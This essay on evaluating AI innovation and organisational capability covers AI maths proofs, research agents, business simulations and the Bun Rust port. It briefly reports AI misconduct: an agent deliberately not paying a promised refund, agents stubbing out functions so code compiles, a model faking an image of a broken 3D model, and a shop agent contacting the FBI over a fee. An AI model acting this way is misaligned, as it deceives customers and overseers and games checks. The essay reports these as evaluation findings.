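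Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different software set-ups, and it solved three more. These attempts were less systematic and don't count towards the score.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of numbers in which every subset has a different sum | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Networks that are nearly two-colourable but need infinitely many colours | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
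| 126 | Prime factors of the sums of pairs from a set | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many links a network can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark scores alone barely separate Astra from the others. The 95% Wilson interval is about 1% to 10% for two successes out of 68, and 0% to about 5% for none. The repeated attempts are more convincing, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten of them, for less than $300 each time. Its two successes in the official run were therefore not luck.

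All the attempts together cost over $220,000, while the official run cost roughly $20,000. For most of the other 63 conjectures, Epoch let Astra make two to five attempts, 172 in total, and none succeeded. Someone who heard only about the five solutions would overestimate how often Astra solves such problems.

The 3% score probably understates Astra's ability to find proofs, because writing one in Lean can take more work than finding it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

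One of Astra's results is on Problem 1, which concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two groups have the same sum. The powers of two work, so for n = 4 one such set is 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another is 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured, in a question that dates from 1931, that the largest number can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got it down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, provided n is large enough, though the proof doesn't show how large n must be.

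No complete solution to any of the 68 problems was known in August 2026, so Astra can't have remembered one. Adamczewski and Bloom think it very likely that solutions to these problems contain significant new ideas, but they don't claim that Astra's proofs do, because even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an existing method. Experts will need time to decide. While trying to understand the disproof of problem 1, Bloom recast it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural.

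People and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### What has survived checking

Companies produced most of the celebrated results of 2026, choosing the problems and setting their own budgets. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom cite, pointed out that this isn't a controlled experiment. The companies announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and don't make clear how much a mathematician guided the system.

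On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes each as solving, or making substantial progress on, a long-standing open problem. One settled a major question in group theory by showing that non-sofic groups exist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*, the text the model generated for all ten would have cost about $2,000 at Sol's prices. OpenAI's researchers helped to write the papers and the Lean proofs, but the company attributed the mathematical arguments to Astra. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that attempts on other major problems had failed, but didn't say how many. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* rightly identified the number of attempts as the missing figure, because ten successes in 20 attempts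 would be a very different result from ten in 2,000.

OpenAI did say how many problems the model had attempted for its next large release. Another unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems, and on 6 October OpenAI published 722 of its manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the groups and special cases for another 27%. That comes to about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

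OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average cost per result of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt, but OpenAI published prompts for only ten of the proofs. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says he would treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

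The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Such repairs are normal in research mathematics. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, which reduces the risk of this kind of error but doesn't remove every doubt.

Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that it means the same as the sentence in the paper. In two prominent cases the meanings didn't quite match. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the paper with the Lean code and found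 that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

The other case is about how fast two n × n tables of numbers can be multiplied. The school method takes about n³ steps. By 2024 mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.371, and many hoped it could approach 2. On 24 November OpenAI claimed to have proved that the exponent is exactly 2.25. Its Lean proof covers only methods that never divide, but the paper's claim also covers methods that do. Epoch avoids this mismatch by fixing the formal statement before the system starts, and Bloom checked the statements that Epoch had to write itself.

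Expert referees can judge more than Lean can. In the First Proof project, mathematicians set problems that they had solved but not yet published. After the February round, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In the second round, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems double-blind, considering novelty as well as correctness. For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. However, referees have to repeat this work for every new system.

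OpenAI tried another way of organising the experts on 26 October, when it announced three more results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data", which outsiders must turn into understanding. On the advice of external experts, the company treated the results differently:

- It simply published its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread and which OpenAI says also settles the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles.
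- It published its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve, and a group of computer scientists agreed to explain it. Two of them had helped to formulate the hypothesis.
- It gave five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, a 1,147-page proof that the equations behind the theory of nuclear forces have a sound mathematical basis. They will decide whether to release it.

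Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, a Polish account, reports that the experts work unpaid and sign no confidentiality agreements. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the computer scientists stressed in an open letter that taking part doesn't certify the result. A day before the announcement, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had advised companies not to choose who sees results first, because this makes access unequal and lets the company use the experts' reputation. The objection is strongest for the physics proof, since nobody outside the group can examine it, whereas anyone can read the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

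| Result | Machine check | Human check, in the latest reports up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's five Erdős problems | Lean proofs of statements that Epoch fixed beforehand | Bloom has written informal accounts; full papers are still to come |
| Ten problems, August | A Lean proof for each | Favourable first reactions from Bloom and others |
| Navier–Stokes, September | Lean proof that differs from the paper | Hansen thinks the Lean version is a solution |
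| 372 groups of results, 6 October | Lean proofs for about 42% | Three manuscripts withdrawn and 14 revised |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, 26 October | Lean proof | Experts had not given a verdict by 7 November |
| Physics proof, 26 October | Proof not public | Five physicists are studying it |
| VP ≠ VNP, 23 November | Lean proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic | No full check on record |
| Matrix multiplication, 24 November | Lean proof of a narrower claim | No independent check announced |

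VP ≠ VNP is a conjecture from 1979 that some easily described formulas cannot be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's proof has passed three independently written checking programs. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) notes that Anthropic also has its own disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A simple mistake is less likely when rival companies reach the same results, but Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described both results as claims on 3 December.

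The results with the strongest evidence of correctness are therefore those that have a Lean proof and whose formal statement people have compared with the original question. These include Astra's five Erdős problems but exclude many of the more spectacular announcements. I would be surprised if most of the others turned out to be wrong, but we have little basis yet for saying how many will.

### A whole research project

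A proof answers a question that somebody else has already made precise. In most research, the scientist also has to decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when an approach isn't working. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work.

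They preferred this to sending AI-written papers to a conference, because conference reviewing is unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result.

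| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The personas paper scored highest on originality, but its reviewer rejected it because the experiments were hard to justify and the conclusions didn't follow. It therefore failed mainly on value. The Stanford studies had a similar result when researchers carried out ideas that had sounded novel.

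The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most had not expected this. The agents began with hypotheses close to those of the human authors, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the negative results as findings. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

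AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human experts later found in the agents' two papers, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good at judging them.

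Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they might have favoured their own approach. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way, which makes it less likely that the software around Opus was to blame. The study lacks a human baseline. The original authors had months, and nobody measured what another team of researchers could have done in six days. The study also predates the release of Astra.

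### Who had the idea, and who had it first

An idea can be new and valuable without coming from the system. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme, and a research group replies that it had already studied the enzyme for years and shared its findings with the model.

Both accounts could be true, because the model could have "helped" even if the researchers contributed a lot. If the group is right, the episode is evidence that the model can aid a discovery, but much weaker evidence that it can make one. To separate the contributions, an investigator would need the full record of what the researchers typed and what the model added. A better test would be to run the model again without the group's findings and see whether it reaches the same result.

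Mathematicians have had an argument of this kind about the non-sofic groups. Fournier-Facio, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American, pointed to two recent papers by human mathematicians that had already advanced the problem. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit in their paper, but that the company's press release made it look as if human research had stalled. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays a report that Sol and Fable later proved the same result in ordinary chat sessions. Perhaps they could have done so earlier if somebody had asked. But by then people knew that the groups existed, so a solver would know whether to look for a proof or a disproof.

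Sometimes a system that seems to have produced a new idea has found an existing one. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Bloom, whose website listed the problems as "open", objected that the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cites the episode as a reason for scrutinising the company's later claims.

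GPT-5 looked up its solutions, so they were not even psychologically creative in Boden's terms. Finding a forgotten paper is still useful, and it would count as aiding invention. If GPT-5 had worked out the proofs without seeing the papers, it would have shown real ability but added nothing to mathematics. An evaluator can distinguish these cases only by knowing what the system had access to, so Epoch has good reason to use an offline library and record each model's training cut-off.

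### Whether recombination counts

Even a result that appears nowhere in the literature may consist of familiar parts. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture depended on a deep result that mathematicians had already proved. A sceptic could say that the model only rearranged what people had already discovered. Bloom similarly noted of Astra's ten results that the system draws on more than a century of human mathematics.

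The usual reply to the objection that AI systems only recombine existing ideas is that people do so too. Darwin developed natural selection after reading Malthus on population, and his idea is still considered new. Boden counted unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas as one form of creativity. If relying on earlier work disqualified an idea, hardly any human invention would count as new.

This reply shows that recombination can produce a new idea, but not that every new combination is one. Patent law has a useful test. An invention must not be obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, even if all its parts are old. The unit-distance disproof does well on this test. Specialists had worked on the problem for decades, and Quanta Magazine reports that the disproof used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to it before. Within days, related techniques had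 solved other important problems, so the idea was evidently useful too. Many of AI's earlier solutions to obscure Erdős problems would do badly on the same test.

Boden's most demanding form of creativity changes the rules or concepts of a field, so that people can think things they couldn't before. Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (many-dimensional tables of numbers), and suggests that AI is now creating general mathematical tools. If mathematicians confirm this and start using the framework for their own questions, that would be much stronger evidence of this kind of creativity than another solved problem.

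People also chose nearly all the questions. They gave OpenAI's model its 4,000 problems, and Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question that other researchers had found worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI systems could innovate in mathematics once somebody had posed the problem. Altman's innovator, which explores a poorly understood phenomenon until it understands it, would also have to find the problem.

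## When can AI do the work of a whole organisation?

Part of an organisation's work is choosing what to work on. Suppose an AI system can order stock for a corner shop, set prices, answer customers and do the accounts when asked. Somebody still has to notice that the milk runs out every Friday, decide whether to give it more shelf space than the bread, remember which supplier delivered short last month, and answer to the authorities if the milk makes a customer ill.

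An organisation does more than complete individual tasks. It also divides and coordinates work, sets goals, retains knowledge of past dealings, bears legal responsibility, and carries on when its staff change. Most tests of AI at work cover individual tasks and leave out most of these other functions.

### Why firms exist, and which firm is meant

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because of transaction costs, the costs of using a market, as Every's *AI Is Transforming the Nature of the Firm* explains. An owner who bought each piece of work from specialists would have to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract for every small job, which is expensive. According to Default State's *The Agentic Firm*, a firm therefore grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task outside.

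Suppose a bookkeeper charges a corner shop $300 a month, and finding and supervising the bookkeeper costs another $50. If the shop can do its own books for $320 of staff time, it should keep them in-house. If an AI agent cuts the $50 to $10, the shop should buy the service instead. Blockworks' *The Coasean Singularity is nigh* argues that websites and email already led companies such as Apple and Nike to rely on global supply chains in this way, and that agents will go further because they can also decide what to pay and what a contract should say. But the same agents could also make the shop's own bookkeeping cheaper, so Coase's rule of comparing the two costs doesn't by itself predict whether firms will shrink.

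Coase's account means that test designers can't treat an organisation's work as a fixed list of tasks. A system could run a company by paying human contractors to do everything it finds difficult. A test should credit the system for this work if a comparable human-run firm would buy the same services, since deciding what to buy and fitting the pieces together is much of what a firm does. It shouldn't credit the system if it pays somebody to make its decisions.

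Whether AI can do the work of a whole organisation also depends on the kind of organisation. A carmaker has to design thousands of parts that fit together, run factories, and deal with recalls and regulators for decades. A corner shop is far simpler, but someone has to stock the shelves by hand. A software company with fifty employees may be an easier case for AI than a shop with two, because most of its work is done on computers.

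If the test required that no people remain in the organisation, an AI system could fail for legal reasons, whatever its abilities. In the United Kingdom, for example, every company must have at least one human director. It seems fairer to let people hold the legally required roles and to record what they do in them. Signing accounts that the system prepared is a legal duty, but a director who has to correct them is doing the organisation's work.

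### Single documents and freelance projects

Evaluators have mostly started by testing AI on single pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a spreadsheet or slides. A typical task takes an expert seven hours.

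Other experts compared the human and AI versions of 220 of these tasks without being told which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result of the seven models tested. OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 that December. More recent results often use a different scale. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter item, gives Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on GDPval-AA v2, an outside evaluator's version of the test, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. If the usual formula for such ratings applies, a 100-point lead means judges would prefer Opus 5's work to Fable 5's about 64% of the time. The rating doesn't measure how often they would prefer it to a professional's.

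GDPval doesn't test most of the ways people in an office work together. Each prompt contains everything the system needs to know, and no task requires talking to a colleague. Real employees often have to find out what their manager wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from the prompts, the models did worse.

Freelance projects are closer to the work of a business, because a client has paid for the whole job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 of them, including animated advertisements, floor plans, 3D models and data analysis. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and a median of 11.5. Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the project counts as automated if at least two think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as equally good. Manus, the best agent in October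 2025, automated 2.5% of the projects and earned $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 that the freelancers had charged.

The two benchmarks appeared in the same month with very different results. GDPval's tasks are shorter and produce mostly office documents, while many of the freelance projects involve design, video or 3D work. Agents made some crude errors, such as delivering corrupted files and an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

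The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best automation rate had risen to 15.8% by July 2026, for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, from when evaluators had seen only 218 of the 240 projects. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence interval, but the 95% Wilson interval for 15.8% of 240 projects is about 12% to 21%.

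Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from better elicitation rather than better models. The early agents could spend $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had up to 24 hours, a full set of professional software, and a second agent that criticised its work until it was satisfactory. Testing agents with these resources still seems a reasonable way to measure capability.

The human standard is also higher than it looks, because the freelancer's version is the reference and so passes by definition. Nobody has hired a second freelancer for each project to measure how often the evaluators would accept that person's work, but the rate would surely be below 100%. A system could therefore match the typical freelancer well before its own acceptance rate reached 100%.

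Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not establish that a system could replace a design studio, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require client contact or teamwork. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, another test of professional work. They concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply full automation of a profession. Their point still holds after later gains, such as the 43.5% on APEX-Agents reported in Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*.

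### A simulated company

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) sets its tasks in a small imaginary software company, where an agent has to browse internal websites, write code, run programs and talk to colleagues. According to *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on the earlier paper, the company has working software for project management, code, files and chat, and language models play the other employees. A script checks each task at several points and gives partial credit for unfinished work.

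The best agent in the first version of the paper completed 24% of the tasks, and the best in a later version completed 30%. Those agents are now old, and a newer test in the same style suggests considerable progress, though its scores aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran 657 tasks from finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support across 40 simulated applications, including imitations of Gmail and Slack. The score is the share of objectives that a model achieves without breaking any of the business's rules. Claude Fable 5 scored 48.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 48.5%.

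Including the rules makes the test more like employment. A salesperson who meets every target by offering forbidden discounts hasn't done the job. But counting objectives gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so the score can be higher than if only finished tasks counted.

These tests give little evidence of whether a company could survive on such work, because they grade each task separately. An agent that orders too many printers in one task doesn't have less money to spend in the next. *AutoVend* (2026) similarly criticises many tests of buying and selling for ending when a transaction is complete, even though a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards.

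### Running a business for months

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, proposed testing an AI by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months (quoted in *An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025). This tests goals, memory and coordination together. However, a profit in one run could come from luck or fraud, and very few human shopkeepers could pass, so failing would be weak evidence that a system can't run an ordinary shop.

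*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests an agent on a much smaller business, a simulated vending machine that starts with $500. The agent emails suppliers, orders stock, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Each job is easy, so the test mainly measures whether the agent stays coherent over months of simulated time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it.

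Results varied widely between runs. Every model had runs that failed badly after it misread a delivery date or forgot an order. In one run, Sonnet decided to close the business, saw that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. Failures didn't cluster around the point where the model's memory filled up, so a larger memory would probably not have prevented them. An owner would care more about these runs than about the average result, because a bankrupt business can't make up its losses later.

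The second version of the benchmark lasts a simulated year. In February 2026 Andon Labs, the company that makes it, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned its $500 into about $8,000. The model also promised a customer a refund and deliberately did not pay it, which would raise its score on a test that measures only the final balance.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with people to stock the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and didn't take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. In a later phase, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly made a profit. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery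 times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. This was a single shop with friendly customers, but the result suggests that adding an AI manager doesn't necessarily make a business well run.

Researchers have since built simulations of larger businesses. *AutoVend* lists tests of a supermarket, a cross-border online shop, and up to four online shops that share a warehouse. It also examines how agents' performance changes with the scale of the business. Scale seems the right thing to vary, since an agent with one vending machine has almost nothing to coordinate. If profit per machine fell sharply between one site and fifty, the evaluator would know that coordination was the weak point.

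None of these tests shows that AI can run a substantial company. No one seems to have published audited accounts for a business that AI ran for a year without human staff.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

The most impressive public example of many agents working together is the rewrite of Bun, a popular tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

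Sumner discussed the translation with Claude for three hours, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide for translating Zig into Rust. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. The agents worked in about 50 successive workflows. Each was a loop in which one copy of Claude wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, so that its justifications wouldn't sway them. At the peak, 64 copies were working at once.

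Coordination failed within two minutes. The copies shared a set of files, and one copy temporarily removed everyone's unfinished changes while another discarded them. Sumner had the workflow changed to forbid the commands responsible, and divided the copies among four separate sets of files. Later he asked for code that compiled, and the copies replaced some of the difficult functions with empty ones. He changed the reviewers' instructions, and the copies stopped doing this a few hours later.

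The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the code took only about two days, but nothing worked at that point. The compiler found roughly 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, until every check passed on all six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and merged the new version. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

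Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a Bun version number newer than the latest standard release. This is outside support for Sumner's statement that the tool now uses the Rust version, but it doesn't confirm the cost or how much work Sumner did himself.

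The table sets the port against the functions of an organisation.

| Function | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing labour | Worked as writers, reviewers and fixers | Sumner decided on the roles |
| Coordination | Took batches of errors and reviewed each other's changes | Sumner watched for problems and had the workflows changed |
| Goals | Worked through lists of errors and failing tests | Sumner chose the project, the strategy and the standard for finishing |
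| Memory | Wrote the guide and recorded how each part of the program uses memory | Sumner read and checked both |
| Legal responsibility | None | Anthropic and its staff remained responsible |
| Lasting | Ran for 11 days, then helped to find and fix bugs | The Bun team maintains the product |

The agents did a small team's work, more than thirty times as fast by Sumner's estimate. Whether that is the work of an organisation depends on whether a team with one assignment counts as an organisation. I don't think it does, because Sumner set the goals and fixed problems in how the agents coordinated. The project also suited agents unusually well, because the old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do and the tests could show whether it did. A company deciding what product to make next has no such specification or tests.

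In his account, Sumner doesn't say how many times he stepped in. The agents were close to managing themselves if he rewrote instructions twenty times in 11 days, but if he did so every half hour, he was managing them full-time, though they were still unusually productive.

### How errors add up

Errors accumulate over a long project. If a project has 100 necessary steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of getting them all right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the system corrects them, the error rate per step falls to 0.1%. The chance of finishing the project with no uncorrected errors is then 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%.

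Checking therefore matters enormously, but a larger project can cancel the gain. With 1,000 steps, the checked system is back at 37%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice, one misunderstanding at the start can cause errors in fifty steps. This can make complete success more likely than the formula predicts, because the same number of errors falls in fewer projects. In an extreme case, a system that gets every step wrong in 1% of its projects and every step right in the rest has the same 1% error rate per step, but completes 99% of its projects.

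It also assumes that the checker doesn't tend to miss the same errors as the worker. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 70% of errors. If they are independent, together they miss 9%. But if a fifth of the errors are of a kind that neither can detect, each must be catching 87.5% of the rest, and together they miss about 21% of all errors. The chance of completing the 100 steps then falls from about 91% to about 81%. Bun's writers and reviewers were copies of the same model. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. These got past the reviewers, the compiler and the tests. Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, but reviewers that made different mistakes from the writers might have caught some of them.

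An AI judge can catch most bad work and still approve more bad work than good if most of what it checks is bad. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and compared it with human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%. At best, if the judge accepted everything the humans did, it caught nearly nine in ten failures, but about 65% of the work it approved was still bad. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. A checker could discover this only by opening the model.

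The success rate on the freelance projects stays flat or rises slightly as the human working time increases, although the formula also implies that longer projects should fail more often. In the programming tasks behind METR's time horizons, longer tasks do fail more often. Human hours are evidently a poor measure of how many steps an AI could get wrong. Current models take minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

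Finally, an organisation can survive failures in most of its steps. A bakery can burn a tray of rolls and open the next day. For a business that is supposed to last, the important number is how often it makes an error it can't survive. A business with a 1% chance of such an error each week has a 59% chance of surviving one year and a 7% chance of surviving five. An evaluator who watched it for a month would probably not see such an error.

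### What a fair test would specify

No published test covers all the functions of an organisation. The specification below is built from the tests in this section, and nobody has adopted it as a standard. It uses an online shop that would normally employ five people, so the result doesn't depend on robots.

| Choice | Specification for the online shop |
|---|---|
| Starting point | A fixed sum of money, existing customers and suppliers, and a general goal from the owner, with no list of tasks |
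| People | One director who performs only legal duties, with a record of every hour worked and every decision made |
| Outside services | Only those that comparable shops buy, such as delivery, with a record of all spending |
| Length | One year, including disruptions such as a supplier's bankruptcy |
| Comparison group | Experienced people running similar shops with the same money and software |
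| Pass mark | At least the median human-run shop's results for profit, solvency and customer satisfaction |
| Conduct | Fraud, unpaid refunds or unauthorised spending fail the run, whatever the profit |
| Checking | Outside accountants inspect the books, and human judges inspect a random sample of the work |

The number of hours the legal director works matters most. A limit of one hour a week would be arbitrary, but it would leave the director no time to manage the shop. The evaluator could also have a person run each shop in another group, using the same AI system. If those shops did much better than the ones with only a legal director, the people running them would still be contributing something that the system couldn't.

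To test the organisation's memory, the evaluator could erase the agents' working memory halfway through the year and have new copies continue from the shop's written records. Human companies face a similar problem whenever an experienced employee leaves. If the new copies couldn't keep the shop running, it would have depended on one long conversation, so it would be hard to call it an organisation.

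One shop wouldn't be enough. Even if ten shops out of ten stayed solvent for the year, the Wilson interval for the true survival rate would still reach down to 72%. Simulations could add hundreds of runs at low cost, provided a few real shops gave similar results. For a carmaker, the evaluator would have to accept weaker evidence, since nobody will let an untested system run ten car companies. The system would have to be tested in one department at a time, which wouldn't show whether it could make the departments work together.

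## Do the categories form a ladder?

A system could run that online shop for a year, satisfy the accountants and never have a new idea. It would do the work of an organisation, which is level five on OpenAI's scale, without being an innovator, which is level four.

If the categories really are levels, a system that meets one should also meet all the levels below it, so a single number would describe it. Anyone who heard that a system had reached level four could conclude that it solves problems at human level and works for days without help. A weaker reading is that the levels only predict the order in which companies will first build each kind of system. That would help with planning, but it wouldn't justify any conclusion about a particular system.

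One objection, made in 2024, is that the five descriptions are distinct applications or outcomes rather than levels. People can easily have one of the abilities described without the others. A good personal assistant acts on an employer's behalf for weeks, though few assistants could solve doctorate-level problems. Many grocery shops, taxi companies and factories run well without employing anyone with a doctorate, because coordinating people takes different skills from solving hard problems. If the same is true of AI, a company's next model might be able to do the work of an organisation but not innovate, or be able to innovate but not work alone for more than an afternoon.

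AI systems might acquire these abilities in a fixed order even though people don't, because AI companies usually train one general model and then build agents and research tools on top of it. To find out, somebody would have to test many systems in all the categories and look at the pattern of results.

### Guttman's test

The social scientist Louis Guttman described a way to test whether categories form a ladder in 1944. Suppose a teacher asks whether each pupil can add, multiply and do long division. If the skills form a ladder, every pupil who can do long division can also multiply, and every pupil who can multiply can also add. The teacher can then tell which skills a pupil has from how many they have. Data with this property are called a Guttman scale.

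An evaluator would write 1 for each of the four upper categories a system meets and 0 for each one it doesn't, in the order reasoner, agent, innovator, organisation. Only five of the 16 possible patterns fit the ladder: 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110 and 1111. The table shows four hypothetical systems.

| System | Reasoner | Agent | Innovator | Organisation | Entries to change before it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
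| W | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

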